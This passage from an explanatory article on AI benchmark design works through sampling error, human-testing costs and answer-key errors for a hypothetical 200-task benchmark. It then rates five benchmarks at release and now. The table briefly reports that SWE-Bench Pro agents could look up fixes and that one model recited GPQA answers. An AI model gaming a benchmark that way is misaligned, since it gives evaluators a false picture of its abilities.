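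The criteria have limits too. They carry equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as a clear definition of the ability being tested. They also favour open benchmarks, because one criterion is access to the test data. Reuel and colleagues say the framework is for public benchmarks and that private ones need further work.

### A benchmark with 200 tasks

Suppose a designer writes 200 private tasks, has ten people try each one, and scores answers by exact match. If a model solves 60%, the sampling error is

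√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If another model takes the same test and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the tasks, their scores have to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Reuel and colleagues repeat a recommendation that benchmarks reliably detect a 1% improvement. Under the same assumption, reducing the margin from six points to one would take about 7,700 tasks. Few designers could write that many carefully. Some Terminal-Bench tasks took more than forty hours of work each, and at that rate even 200 tasks would take more than 8,000 hours.

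At ten minutes each, the 2,000 human attempts would take 333 hours. They would give a good estimate of average human performance but not of each task's difficulty. If half of all people can solve a task, the share of ten testers who solve it will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

Now suppose each task takes an eight-hour day. The costs below use the lowest rate that the ARC Prize Foundation paid its testers for ARC-AGI-2, $115 for 90 minutes:

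| | Ten-minute tasks | Day-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing for 200 tasks | 333 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Payment to testers | About $26,000 | About $1.2 million |
| Tasks possible with 333 hours and ten testers each | 200 | 4 |
| Sampling error with that many tasks, at 60% | 3.5 points | 24 points |

With one tester per task instead of ten, 333 hours would cover 41 day-long tasks and reduce the error to about eight points. But one person's failure is weak evidence of whether a task is easy for people.

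Exact matching also becomes less suitable for longer tasks, because a day's work rarely ends in one short answer. If an expert instead needs an hour to judge each result, evaluating ten models on 200 tasks takes 2,000 hours. For short tasks, exact matching costs almost nothing, but mistakes in the answer key can lower scores. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that correctly solves 60% of the tasks will score about 57%, however many tasks there are.

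Keeping tasks private also makes scores less precise. The designer could send a developer a different 50 of the 200 tasks for each test to avoid revealing them all at once, but the sampling error would double to about seven points and the unseen tasks would run out after four tests.

### Five benchmarks at release and now

None of the five benchmarks below meets all four requirements today. At release, HellaSwag came closest, and ARC-AGI-3 also came close if a game counts as easy when two in ten players succeed. SWE-Bench Pro is the only one that has become harder to game, and this happened after models had learned to solve most of it.

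| Benchmark | Time | Easy for people | Hard for machines | Cheap to score | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | At release | Yes: 95.6% | Yes: best model 47.3% | Yes | Mostly: filtered against models of the time |
| | Now | Yes | No: a small model reached about 92% in 2025 | Yes | No: the same model scored about 70% without the scene |
| GPQA | At release | No: specialists 65%, outsiders 34% | Yes: best model 39% | Yes | Partly: web search helped outsiders little |
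| | Now | No | No: saturated | Yes | No: one model recited 35% of the main set with answers |
| SWE-Bench Pro | At release | No: professional work | Yes: best model 23.3% | Yes, but with many faulty tests | No: agents could look up fixes |
| | Now | No | No: 99.4% on the repaired version | Yes, with corrected tests | Better: separate scoring and restricted network access |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At release | Partly: at least two players finished each game | Yes: best model about 0.5% | Yes | Mostly: hidden games differ from public ones |
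| | Now | Partly | No: 100% with a company's own settings | Yes | Less: companies can train on similar games |
| FrontierMath Erdős | At release | No: nobody had solved the problems | Yes: best model 3% | Yes: a program checks the proofs | Yes: there were no solutions to copy |
| | Now | No | Less: OpenAI's proofs solved many | Yes | Less: models can train on published solutions |
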